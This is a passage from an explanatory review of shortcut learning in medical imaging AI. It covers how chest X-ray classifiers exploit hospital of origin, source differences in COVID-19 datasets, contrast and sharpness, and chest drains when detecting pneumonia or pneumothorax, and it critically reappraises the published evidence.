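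Ong Ly and colleagues describe their estimates as accurate to within 4% on average, but overestimates and underestimates cancel in that average. The typical absolute error is about 0.05. The estimate predicted the external score better than the internal score did in eight of eleven comparisons. For networks trained on CheXpert, the internal AUC of 0.79 was closer to the external scores of 0.77 and 0.76 than the estimate of 0.72 was.

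The method assumes that histogram information won't transfer and that structural information will. The researchers tested the first assumption by running the shuffled networks on shuffled external images, and the average AUC was 0.52. The second assumption is less secure because letters on a film and a tube in the chest are also structures, and shuffling reveals them only if they change the overall brightness enough. Some histogram information may also be medically relevant. For example, obesity changes the distribution of brightness in an X-ray and raises the risk of an enlarged heart.

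A more basic problem is that the formula subtracts the shuffled network's whole score, as if the normal network had used all the same information. Training on shuffled images shows only that the diagnosis can be predicted from the histogram. On the largest set of ECGs, the shuffled network scored 0.88 and the normal one 0.90, so the formula estimated an external AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. But the normal network scored 0.70 on ECGs from another hospital, so it had learned something from the shape of the heartbeat that still worked there, even though the shuffled data alone would have given it nearly the same internal score.

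## Hospital of origin as a predictor of disease

Hospitals differ in how their X-rays look and in how many of their patients are ill. If developers pool images from two hospitals and one has far more pneumonia than the other, any trace of the hospital in an image also helps predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues showed how badly this can distort a test by rebuilding CheXNet and training it on pooled X-rays from two hospitals.

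### Pneumonia at three hospitals

The study used 158,323 frontal X-rays: all 112,120 from ChestX-ray14, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. The labels listed pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the ChestX-ray14 images, and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

The researchers attribute this gap to differences in the patients and the labelling. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports also counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used.

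They trained one network on ChestX-ray14, one on Mount Sinai and one on both, and kept the Indiana images purely for testing. The AUCs for pneumonia on unseen images were:

| Training images | ChestX-ray14 test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

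The pooled network had an internal AUC of 0.931, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. It scored 0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and 0.733 against 0.750 on ChestX-ray14. A combined test set can have a higher AUC than either of its parts because it adds pairs in which the diseased and the healthy image come from different hospitals, so the pooled network's advantage must come from those pairs.

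A doctor would see the difference as more false alarms on the Indiana images. For each test set, the researchers chose a cut-off at which the network caught 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening tool might. At these cut-offs, the pooled network correctly cleared 71% of the images without pneumonia in the combined test set, but only 23% of those from Indiana.

Pooling did not obviously make the network worse at Indiana, where its AUC of 0.815 was the highest of the three, although the 95% interval (0.745 to 0.885) overlapped with the others. However, the internal test gave an AUC of 0.931, which overestimated the network's performance at Indiana.

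### A rule that ignores the image

After external review, Zech and colleagues added a trivial rule to the comparison. It gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every ChestX-ray14 image the same low score, without using anything else. Its AUC follows almost entirely from the size of the two test sets, 8,388 and 22,062 images, and the prevalence of pneumonia in each. With the rounded prevalences of 34.2% and 1.2%, the combined test set contains roughly:

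| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 2,869 | 5,519 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 265 | 21,797 |
| Total | 3,134 | 27,316 |

Now draw one image with pneumonia and one without. Let a be the chance that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai, and b the chance that the other is from ChestX-ray14:

a = 2,869 / 3,134 ≈ 0.915

b = 21,797 / 27,316 ≈ 0.798

The rule ranks the pair correctly if both of these things happen, which has a probability of ab ≈ 0.730. If the two images come from the same hospital, their scores are tied. The probability of a tie is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b ≈ 0.252, and a tie counts as half. So

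AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2 ≈ 0.857.

The paper reports 0.861, with an interval of 0.855 to 0.866. The small difference presumably comes from rounding and the mix of images in the test set. Either way, a rule that uses no information from the lungs scores higher in the combined test than any of the three networks did within a single hospital.

Only a quarter of the pairs contain two images from the same hospital, and on those the pooled network's AUCs were 0.805 and 0.733. By the same arithmetic, to reach 0.931 overall, it must have correctly ranked about 98% or more of the pairs that combine a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and a ChestX-ray14 image without it.

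Some of that may be possible without the network learning to tell the hospitals apart. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that ChestX-ray14 images rarely show pneumonia, yet it scored 0.862 in the combined test. It evidently gave higher scores to Mount Sinai images, perhaps because those patients were sicker or because it had learned to associate portable scans with pneumonia. The further rise to 0.931, with almost no improvement within either hospital, is hard to explain without the hospital shortcut.

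### Recognising the hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify where an X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of the 22,062 test images from ChestX-ray14 and 8,386 of the 8,388 from Mount Sinai, over 99.9% in both cases, and for 737 of the 771 from Indiana, or 96%.

The small metal side markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture were especially influential, but they weren't necessary. When the researchers divided the network's last layer of image features into a 7 by 7 grid, an average of 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify a ChestX-ray14 image with at least 95% certainty. This count slightly overstates how widespread the signal is, because each cell draws on a large area of the original image.

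In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave networks only a small square from the centre of each X-ray, enlarged to the usual input size. With a square of 8 by 8 pixels, a network distinguished images in MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert from images in ChestX-ray14 or PadChest with 99.6% accuracy. It identified the exact archive 73% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Side markers and lettering would not normally fall in that square, so the network probably used differences in how each archive produced or processed its images.

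The problem remains when a network is trained on a single hospital's images. In all 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished portable scans taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

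### Varying the gap in prevalence

These results show that the hospital can be identified from an X-ray and that it predicts pneumonia. To test whether a pneumonia network uses this information, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every cohort, the overall prevalence of pneumonia was 5% and the disease was equally common in men and women, but its distribution between the hospitals differed.

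The table gives the AUCs of networks trained on each cohort. The middle column gives the AUC of predicting disease from the hospital alone, calculated with the formula above for a test set with the same prevalences.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia in ChestX-ray14 | Hospital alone | Internal test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
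| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose with the gap in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. Because it rose even when most of the cases came from ChestX-ray14, the increase can't be explained by Mount Sinai's cases being easier to recognise. At Indiana, where information about the other two hospitals is useless, all four networks trained on skewed data scored lower than the one trained on balanced data.

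The fall at Indiana is less certain than the rise in the internal test. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the intervals are wide, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort and 0.552 to 0.730 for the most skewed one. Internal and external scores differed significantly in all four skewed cohorts (p = 0.027 or less) but not in the balanced one (p = 0.88). The researchers did not report a test of whether the external scores differed between cohorts.

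This is the study's strongest evidence, because the researchers changed one thing and the network's behaviour changed with it. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) builds on the same idea. It notes that whenever a shortcut, such as a hospital or a chest drain, correlates strongly with a label, disease prevalence must differ greatly between patients with and without the shortcut. It adds that large pretrained image models don't solve the problem.

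Classic overfitting cannot explain the results, because the researchers used early stopping and calculated every AUC on unseen patients. Zech and colleagues note that a network left to train indefinitely would eventually do badly on internal tests too, whereas theirs did better on internal tests as the shortcut became more useful. They used the same DenseNet-121 for all five cohorts, so the experiment isolates the effect of the data at a fixed capacity. A smaller network might have behaved the same way.

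### COVID-19 detectors with one source for each diagnosis

In the pooled pneumonia data, the hospital predicted the diagnosis well but not perfectly, whereas in the training data of many early COVID-19 detectors, the source of an image predicted it perfectly. The main training set that DeGrave and colleagues assembled to imitate those data had 408 positive images and 112,120 negative ones. The two groups had no source in common, so a rule that used only the source would have had an AUC of 1.

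Because such data contain no exceptions to the source shortcut, a network can reach zero training error by recognising the source, without memorising any images. This may be why reducing capacity did not help. DeGrave and colleagues replaced their DenseNet-121 with the older and simpler AlexNet, and then with a logistic regression on 1,024 fixed features from a network trained on photographs. Neither narrowed the gap between internal and external scores. They themselves suggest that the theory they were testing concerned a different training method, which gives extra weight to rare groups, whereas they had used standard training.

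They also measured how strongly the network responded to features unrelated to COVID-19. Swapping the side markers between a negative and a positive image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about a million for the negative image and lowered them by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Shoulders tended to sit higher in the positive images, and moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. Moving random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. These results are for individual images, so the average effect may be much smaller.

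The problem persisted when both diagnoses came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues tested this with 96,270 negative images from a hospital in Valencia and 1,596 positive ones from the surrounding hospital system. The network again did well on internal tests and badly on external ones. The two collections still differed in the hospitals and years they covered.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar effect when they trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. When the COVID-19 images came from Germany and the pneumonia images from ChestX-ray14, the AUC was 1.00 on unseen images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. An AUC this far below 0.5 suggests that the network was using features whose association with the disease was reversed at the new hospitals.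 When both classes came from the Valencia region, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63, so matching the region helped but left a large gap.

The gap is more striking because the researchers in that study had cropped every image to a box around the lungs, to remove lettering in the corners, and had frozen nearly all of a ResNet50 network pretrained on photographs. This left only about 184,000 weights to train on the X-rays, a small fraction of what DenseNet-121 has, yet the network could still tell the sources apart.

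They then continued training the first network on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert, which improved its accuracy on those sources. They hoped this had taught it to ignore the differences between sources. But all the images for each diagnosis again came from a single source, so the network may just have learned to recognise the new sources, and heatmaps did not show whether it had.

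Ben Ahmed and colleagues list about a dozen papers by other groups whose data contained an even cruder shortcut. These papers took their pneumonia or healthy images from a collection of images of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients averaged over 40, so a network could do very well by relying on the size of the ribcage.

### Contrast and sharpness

A developer can crop out side markers and exclude images of children. Differences in contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's processing, are harder to remove because signs of disease are themselves differences in contrast. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to check a dataset for contrast and sharpness shortcuts before training a disease classifier on it.

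They took 46,894 MIMIC-CXR X-rays with no findings, randomly split them into two halves, and altered the contrast of one half. They then trained a network to tell the halves apart. Since none of the patients had a recorded disease, the network could only learn the difference in contrast. They did the same for sharpness and called the resulting networks "shortcut detectives".

Each detective had to pass two checks on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same months. First, it had to perform near chance when separating positive from negative images, to make sure that it wasn't responding to COVID-19 itself. Second, it had to separate the two groups almost perfectly after the researchers added an artificial difference in contrast or sharpness between them. Detectives based on five network designs, with between 8 million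 and 138 million parameters, passed both checks.

The detectives were then run on other COVID-19 datasets. On COVIDx, a popular public collection, the sharpness detective separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detective with 0.81. On three datasets that medical researchers had put together, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

Finally, they trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and one on the Henry Ford images, which were similar in number, and tested both on the other three datasets:

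| Training data | Internal test | Wisconsin | Valencia region | US multi-hospital archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone choosing between the two classifiers on internal scores would have picked the wrong one. A score of 0.78 is also more believable for COVID-19, which often leaves no visible trace on a chest X-ray. The detectives show that contrast and sharpness predict the label in COVIDx, but the comparison doesn't prove that these properties caused the collapse. COVIDx probably contains other source differences, and the researchers did not alter contrast or sharpness to see whether the COVIDx classifier changed its answers.

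The detectives also distinguished real X-rays from synthetic ones produced by a generative model trained on the same archive. The contrast detective's AUC was 0.05, which is nearly perfect separation with the labels reversed. Developers who use synthetic images to make up for a shortage of one diagnosis could therefore create the same kind of source shortcut as those who combine data from two hospitals.

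### Shortcuts that an external test misses

Most of the evidence so far relies on external tests to expose the shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) warn that such a test can be too lenient. Half of their network's performance survived on external data, but that half may have come partly from how patients were positioned rather than from signs of disease. The difference in positioning was present in both of their datasets, and they had already shown that the network responded to the position of the shoulders.

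They conclude from this that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much positioning contributed to the external score. Their evidence is weaker for patient sex and beam direction, because they did not show that the COVID-19 detector used either.

A second hospital in the same country may also be too similar to the first to reveal shortcuts. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, trained ten published COVID-19 detector designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospitals. The models did about as well as radiologists on British patients, including those at a separate hospital trust in Leeds, but poorly on patients from Granada in Spain. Shortcuts are only one possible reason for the poor results in Granada. The Spanish images all came from one type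 of scanner and had already been cropped, and 76 of the 426 positive ones showed no visible sign of COVID-19.

### When a second hospital's data lowers performance

Developers often hope to avoid these problems by adding data from more hospitals. Compton and colleagues tested this with MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. For each pair of archives and each of nine labels, they trained one DenseNet-121 on the first archive and another on both, then tested the two networks on unseen images from both archives.

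They divided the test images into four groups, those with and without the disease from each hospital, and compared the networks' accuracy in whichever group was worst. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), which is surprising because the test always included images from that hospital. Some of the benefit in the remaining settings came from having more images. When they kept the total number of images fixed, adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of settings.

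Compton and colleagues attribute the harm done by a second hospital to the difference in disease prevalence between hospitals. If hospital A has more of a disease than hospital B, the aligned images are those with the disease from A and those without it from B, and the rest are exceptions. A network that uses the hospital as a shortcut should gain accuracy on the aligned images and lose it on the exceptions. This pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 settings where the second hospital did harm, and in 44 of the 47 the worst group consisted of exceptions.

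For most diseases, the harm was greater when the added hospital had a lower prevalence than the original one. This could also be because adding many healthy patients lowers the overall prevalence in the training set, which makes a network less likely to predict disease for any patient. Accuracy depends on a fixed cut-off, so the network would miss more cases even if its predictions did not depend on the hospital. This less easily explains the loss of accuracy on exceptions, because they include A's healthy patients, and a network that predicts disease less often should classify them better.

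The effect also depended on the disease. Extra data almost always improved worst-group accuracy for an enlarged heart but often lowered it for pneumonia, even though the prevalence of both varied widely between hospitals. Pneumonia is much harder to detect, with a median worst-group accuracy of 0.16, compared with 0.36 for an enlarged heart. Compton and colleagues suggest that using the hospital as a cue helps a network's predictions more when the disease is hard to see, but they also mention that the hospitals may have labelled pneumonia differently.

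These results are consistent with the higher score that Zech and colleagues got at Indiana after pooling. Extra images can improve a network's overall ranking of patients, measured by AUC, while the hospital shortcut makes the network worse for one group. Balancing the prevalences helped in 45 of the 47 harmful settings, although in some of those, training on a single hospital's data still gave better results.

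### Later tests on X-rays and mammograms

Rafferty and Rajan (2025) confirmed in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that networks can easily recognise where an image came from. They trained a DenseNet-161 to sort X-rays into the same four archives that Compton and colleagues used. The network recognised every test image from ChestX-ray14 and had an overall F1 score of 0.993, even though the researchers had restricted the data to one beam direction.

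They also trained seven network designs to detect disease on one archive at a time. Those trained on ChestX-ray14 had average AUCs of 0.87 to 0.92 on unseen images from that archive, 0.72 to 0.90 on PadChest and 0.48 to 0.54 on CheXpert. The drop depended more on which archives were used for training and testing than on the network design. They take this as evidence that the data matter more than the architecture.

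Shortcuts alone probably cannot explain such large drops. Their DenseNet-161 fell from 0.88 on MIMIC-CXR to 0.50 on CheXpert, whereas the DenseNet that Ong Ly's team trained on MIMIC-CXR still scored 0.73 on CheXpert. The scores also varied erratically. Two closely related networks trained on CheXpert scored 0.59 and 0.88 on PadChest, and each score came from a single training run. The labels may be part of the problem. Two radiologists checked 240 images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in either archive.

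Reducing how much a network encodes about the hospital does not reliably improve its performance at a new one. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) measured how well a probe could identify the hospital from a network's internal features. Pretraining on unlabelled images from several hospitals raised the AUC for pneumonia at a new hospital by about 0.095. Additional training to hide the hospital made it harder for the probe to identify, but improved the AUC only in some cases.

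The closest recent parallel to the pooling experiments comes from mammography. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with images from a Canadian screening programme, where suspicious findings are rare. They added positive cases from a Chinese archive, an American archive of scanned films, or both. All the negative images came from the Canadian programme, so every outside image was positive, much as in the COVID-19 datasets.

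Adding Chinese cases to the training data lowered the AUC on Canadian test images from 0.737 to 0.644. Adding American cases lowered it to 0.640, and adding both lowered it to 0.620. The same pretrained network could tell the three sources apart almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998), even though the researchers kept its image features fixed and trained only a small output layer. They conclude that the extra cases pushed the classifier towards detecting the source of an image instead of disease.

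One of their results counts against this explanation. When they tested the classifiers on sets that combined outside positives with Canadian negatives, the AUCs were only 0.648 to 0.653. A classifier that used outside origin as a sign of disease should have done extremely well, as the pooled pneumonia network did in its combined test. The makeup of the training batches may be a better explanation. Each batch of 80 images had 20 positives, whatever their source, so outside cases replaced Canadian ones, and the classifier trained on fewer examples of the subtle findings that the Canadian test depended on.

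## Chest drains as a stand-in for collapsed lung

Chest drains are a more persistent shortcut than one hospital's side markers because hospitals everywhere use drains. They are a standard treatment for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. A network that relies on drains will identify many patients with a pneumothorax, but only those who have already been diagnosed.

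A classifier that relies on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung can miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, those without a drain. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, note that a pneumothorax can become a life-threatening emergency and that treatment depends on someone reading the X-ray in time. At a Munich hospital, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, measured an average wait of an hour and a half for the report on such an X-ray, which an experienced radiologist can read in a minute or two. Software could move likely cases to the front of the queue, but this does little for patients who already have a drain.

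Doctors sometimes only observe a pneumothorax and sometimes operate, but often they insert a drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. They then take more X-rays to check on the lung, and the reports may still mention the pneumothorax, so one patient can contribute a single image before treatment and many after it. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) found that the 43% of ChestX-ray14 patients with more than one image account for 84% of the dataset, and that 151 patients have more than 50 images each.

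For this shortcut, the aligned images show both a pneumothorax and a drain, or neither. The exceptions are images of patients with an untreated pneumothorax and no drain, and of patients with a drain but no pneumothorax.

### Checking the labels by eye

Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed about 700 images from ChestX-ray14, 50 for each label, and 714 from MURA, a Stanford collection of arm and shoulder X-rays. Oakden-Rayner judged the ChestX-ray14 labels by two standards. Under the permissive standard, a label was accepted if the finding was plausibly visible. The stricter standard was closer to what a radiologist would report in practice.

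Even by the permissive standard, only 80% of the atelectasis labels, 70% of the enlarged heart labels and 60% of the pneumonia labels were right. By the stricter standard, all three were close to 50%. Only 14% of the emphysema labels passed the permissive standard. Most of the images labelled emphysema showed air under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema), which the labelling software had not distinguished from the lung disease.

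Oakden-Rayner attributes much of the error to the reports, which don't fully describe the images. A radiologist may write only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray, or leave out a finding that doesn't matter to the referring doctor. The review is also limited because one person did it without the patients' histories. When Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists check labels in other archives, the radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images.

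The pneumothorax labels looked much better, and 90% were correct. But 80% of the positive images had a chest drain, and in many of these the lung no longer looked collapsed. Oakden-Rayner asks what a model could learn from such labels "other than the appearance of chest tubes". Only 60% of the labels were correct among the positive images without a drain.

### Hidden stratification

A label such as "pneumothorax" covers patients who differ in important ways, and a model can score well on average but poorly on some of them. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, and suggest three ways to find it: experts can identify and label the important subgroups in advance, a person can look for patterns in the model's mistakes, or a program can group the images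 automatically.

A radiologist reviewing the errors of a DenseNet-121, which Zech had trained on ChestX-ray14 to reproduce CheXNet, noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether a drain was present. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. At a cut-off that cleared half of the images without a pneumothorax, the model detected 99% of the cases with a drain and 85% of those without.

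The paper gives the share of test positives with a drain as 80%, which doesn't quite fit these scores. If the researchers compared both groups with the same negative images, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the two. With w as the share of positives that had drains,

0.87 = 0.94w + 0.77(1 − w),

which gives w ≈ 0.59. A share of 80% would give an overall AUC of about 0.91. The paper does not describe the negatives, so the two groups may have had different ones. A later count for the dataset's official test set, by Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, is 1,692 positives with drains and 973 without, or 63%. The share affects how far the overall score overstates performance on untreated patients, but not whether the network relies on drains.

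The researchers found the same pattern with an automatic search that clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error cluster and 84% in a low-error one. The method worked much less well on MURA, where the clusters barely separated the known subgroups.

Other experiments in the paper show that a network can do badly on a subgroup without using a shortcut. A network for hip fractures detected 98% overall but 90% of the subtle ones. In a set of everyday photographs, removing three quarters of the dolphins from the training data cut accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%. Giving a quarter of the dolphins random labels instead cut it to 73%. Untreated pneumothoraces may also be subtle, relatively few and badly labelled, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself show that the network uses drains.

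### The same gap at a second hospital

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, looked for the gap in networks trained on a different archive. They trained DenseNet-121 models on up to 24,000 CheXpert images, half of them with a pneumothorax, and tested them on both CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. Each test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. Only the share of positives with drains varied:

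| Positives with a drain | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images improved every score, but most of the gap remained. On CheXpert, the gap narrowed from 0.10 to 0.08.

At the second hospital, the AUC fell by 0.04 on the drained cases and by 0.11 on the undrained ones. A model that relies on drains can therefore pass an external test if most of the positives have them. Suppose 80% do at both hospitals. By the weighted average above, the AUC would be about 0.83 on CheXpert and 0.78 on ChestX-ray14. A developer could reasonably take that for the usual drop at a new hospital, and would not see the AUC of 0.66 for untreated patients unless someone had labelled the drains.

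Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe their networks as "memorizing" chest drains, but a feature that also helps on another hospital's images isn't memorised in the stricter sense.

Models trained on images and text together show a similar gap. These models learn to match X-rays with their written reports, and can then classify an image by whether it fits "Chest Pneumothorax" better than "Chest No Findings". In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on ChestX-ray14, using an adjusted precision-recall score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher when the positive patients had drains. According to the abstract, all six did worse without drains, but in the results CXR-CLIP is an exception. It did no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in a separate test on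 MIMIC-CXR, so it had little performance to lose.

### Whether untreated cases are just harder to see

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues themselves raise the objection that untreated cases may be harder to detect. Radiologists often miss small untreated pneumothoraces, so a network that didn't use drains at all might miss them too. Treated cases could instead be the harder ones, because a drain that works re-expands the lung and leaves less to see. Comparing scores with and without drains can't separate the effect of the drain from the difficulty of the cases, since the two groups contain different patients.

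A better test is to compare pneumothoraces of the same size. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, ran a public version of CheXNet on 6,258 Munich X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 1,476 of whom had a pneumothorax on one side. Two medical students, with a radiology resident checking doubtful cases, had recorded the drains and the widest gap between the lung and the chest wall. The researchers then set the network the hardest version of the task, which was to separate undrained patients with a pneumothorax from drained patients without one:

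| Width of the gap | Share of cases with a drain | AUC, undrained cases against drained controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 72% | 0.593 (0.542–0.644) |
| 1–2 cm | 76% | 0.483 (0.418–0.548) |
| Over 2 cm | 72% | 0.550 (0.495–0.605) |

Drains were about equally common in pneumothoraces of every size, so the untreated cases at this hospital were not smaller. If small size were the problem, the network should also have done better on large pneumothoraces, but it did not. When the researchers reversed the comparison, so that the patients with a pneumothorax had drains and the controls did not, the AUCs rose to between 0.80 and 0.88.

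This makes it very hard to explain the gap by size. It does not show whether the network responds to the drain itself or to something that accompanies it, such as signs of recent surgery. Editing only the drain out of an image would separate the two, but the Munich team did not try this. Rueckel and colleagues, who worked with X-rays from the same collection, also warn that some drained controls may have had a small remaining pneumothorax that doesn't show on an X-ray. That could hardly explain the high scores these images received, since the network would have had nothing to detect.

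Human readers' scores provide another check on how difficult the images are. Rudolph and colleagues used 563 upright X-rays from the emergency department, free of drains and other foreign objects. Three senior radiologists set the reference standard. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.964 for radiology residents, 0.837 for residents in other specialties and 0.719 for CheXNet. A change of hospital probably doesn't explain the network's low score, because on the same images it detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.897, slightly above the 0.864 that its developers had reported.

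Other models have also done well on undrained cases. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings. Its AUC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.986 on X-rays without drains and 0.981 overall. The company that sells the system funded the study and employs most of its authors, though Oakden-Rayner was also an author. The test images came from the same population as the training images. Removing the drained X-rays also removed patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, so the 0.986 doesn't show whether a drain alone would cause a false alarm. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* left out drained images altogether, and its models reached AUCs above 0.94.

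Rueckel's team compared two of their own systems on the same test images, so the cases were equally difficult for both. For the first system, they had outlined the pneumothorax in about half of the positive training images. Its AUC was 0.601 on images without drains and 0.767 on images with them. For the second, they used outlines in all the positive images and added data from more clinics, and the AUCs were 0.831 and 0.892. The gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.06 on the same patients, so much of the original gap must have come from the first system. But it may have shrunk partly because two scores near 1 can't be far apart.

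In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet50 networks to detect pneumothorax and found that the predicted probability was higher when a drain was present, even in patients without a pneumothorax. Case difficulty can't explain this result, because these patients' X-rays contain no collapse that could be easy or hard to see. The result is therefore evidence that the networks respond to drains or to something closely tied to them, although case difficulty may still add to the gap in some datasets.

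### Errors in the disease and drain labels

Wrong disease labels are a more serious problem for the original comparison than case difficulty. In Oakden-Rayner's audit, 40% of the undrained "pneumothorax" images did not show one. Suppose the same was true of the 2020 test set. A perfect detector would rank the true cases above every negative, but it could only rank the mislabelled ones at chance. Its AUC on the undrained group would be

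0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

The network's 0.77 is close to that ceiling, so label errors alone could explain most of its gap. But the 60% figure comes from only about ten images. With six correct out of ten, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and at 88% the ceiling would be 0.94. The same uncertainty affects the tests by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues on ChestX-ray14, and may partly explain the large fall on undrained cases there. It does not affect the Munich results, because people labelled those images directly.

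Mistakes in the drain labels mostly make the gap look smaller than it is. If annotators mix up drained and undrained positives at random, each group's measured score moves toward the other's. With true AUCs of 0.94 and 0.77 and one image in ten in the wrong group, the measured scores would be about 0.92 and 0.79.

*Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes NEATX, a public set of drain labels. Two people without medical training studied guides to chest tubes, then looked for drains in 3,709 pneumothorax images from ChestX-ray14. The researchers kept the 3,543 images on which both were certain. A network trained on these labels detected drains with an AUC of 0.90 against a radiologist's labels, so the annotations seem reasonably good. However, dropping the uncertain images may have removed the faintest drains. Those would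 be hard for a network to use as a shortcut, so the remaining images may overstate the gap.

NEATX covers only patients with a pneumothorax, so Sourget's team trained a drain detector on it and used the detector to label the other images. Pedersen and colleagues later used the detector's output in a layer-by-layer study of MedCLIP, one of the six image-and-text models. They inspected five images that the detector had labelled as having no drain and found a drain in three of them.

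The detector also seems to find drains that aren't there. It marked 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax as having a drain, compared with 13% of the Munich controls, who were probably sicker than average. This is probably because it was trained only on pneumothorax images, where drains are very common. These errors could have widened or narrowed the gap in the six-model study, so its size is uncertain.

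### Drains, ECG wires and the gap between men and women

If a network relies on drains, it may perform differently on two groups of patients because one has more drains. Earlier researchers found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women, even when the training data contained equal numbers of both. They looked for a biological cause and ruled out the shadow of breast tissue.

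Olesen and colleagues found a better explanation with slice discovery, which searches for groups of images on which a model does badly. They took the network's internal features for each image, compressed them to 128 numbers, and clustered the images with and without the disease separately. Then they picked the clusters with the largest and smallest average squared error between the predicted probability and the label, and looked at what the images had in common. This method can find groups that nobody thought to record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) cautions that it can also miss groups, because training pushes networks to discard irrelevant variation and clustering can only use what remains.

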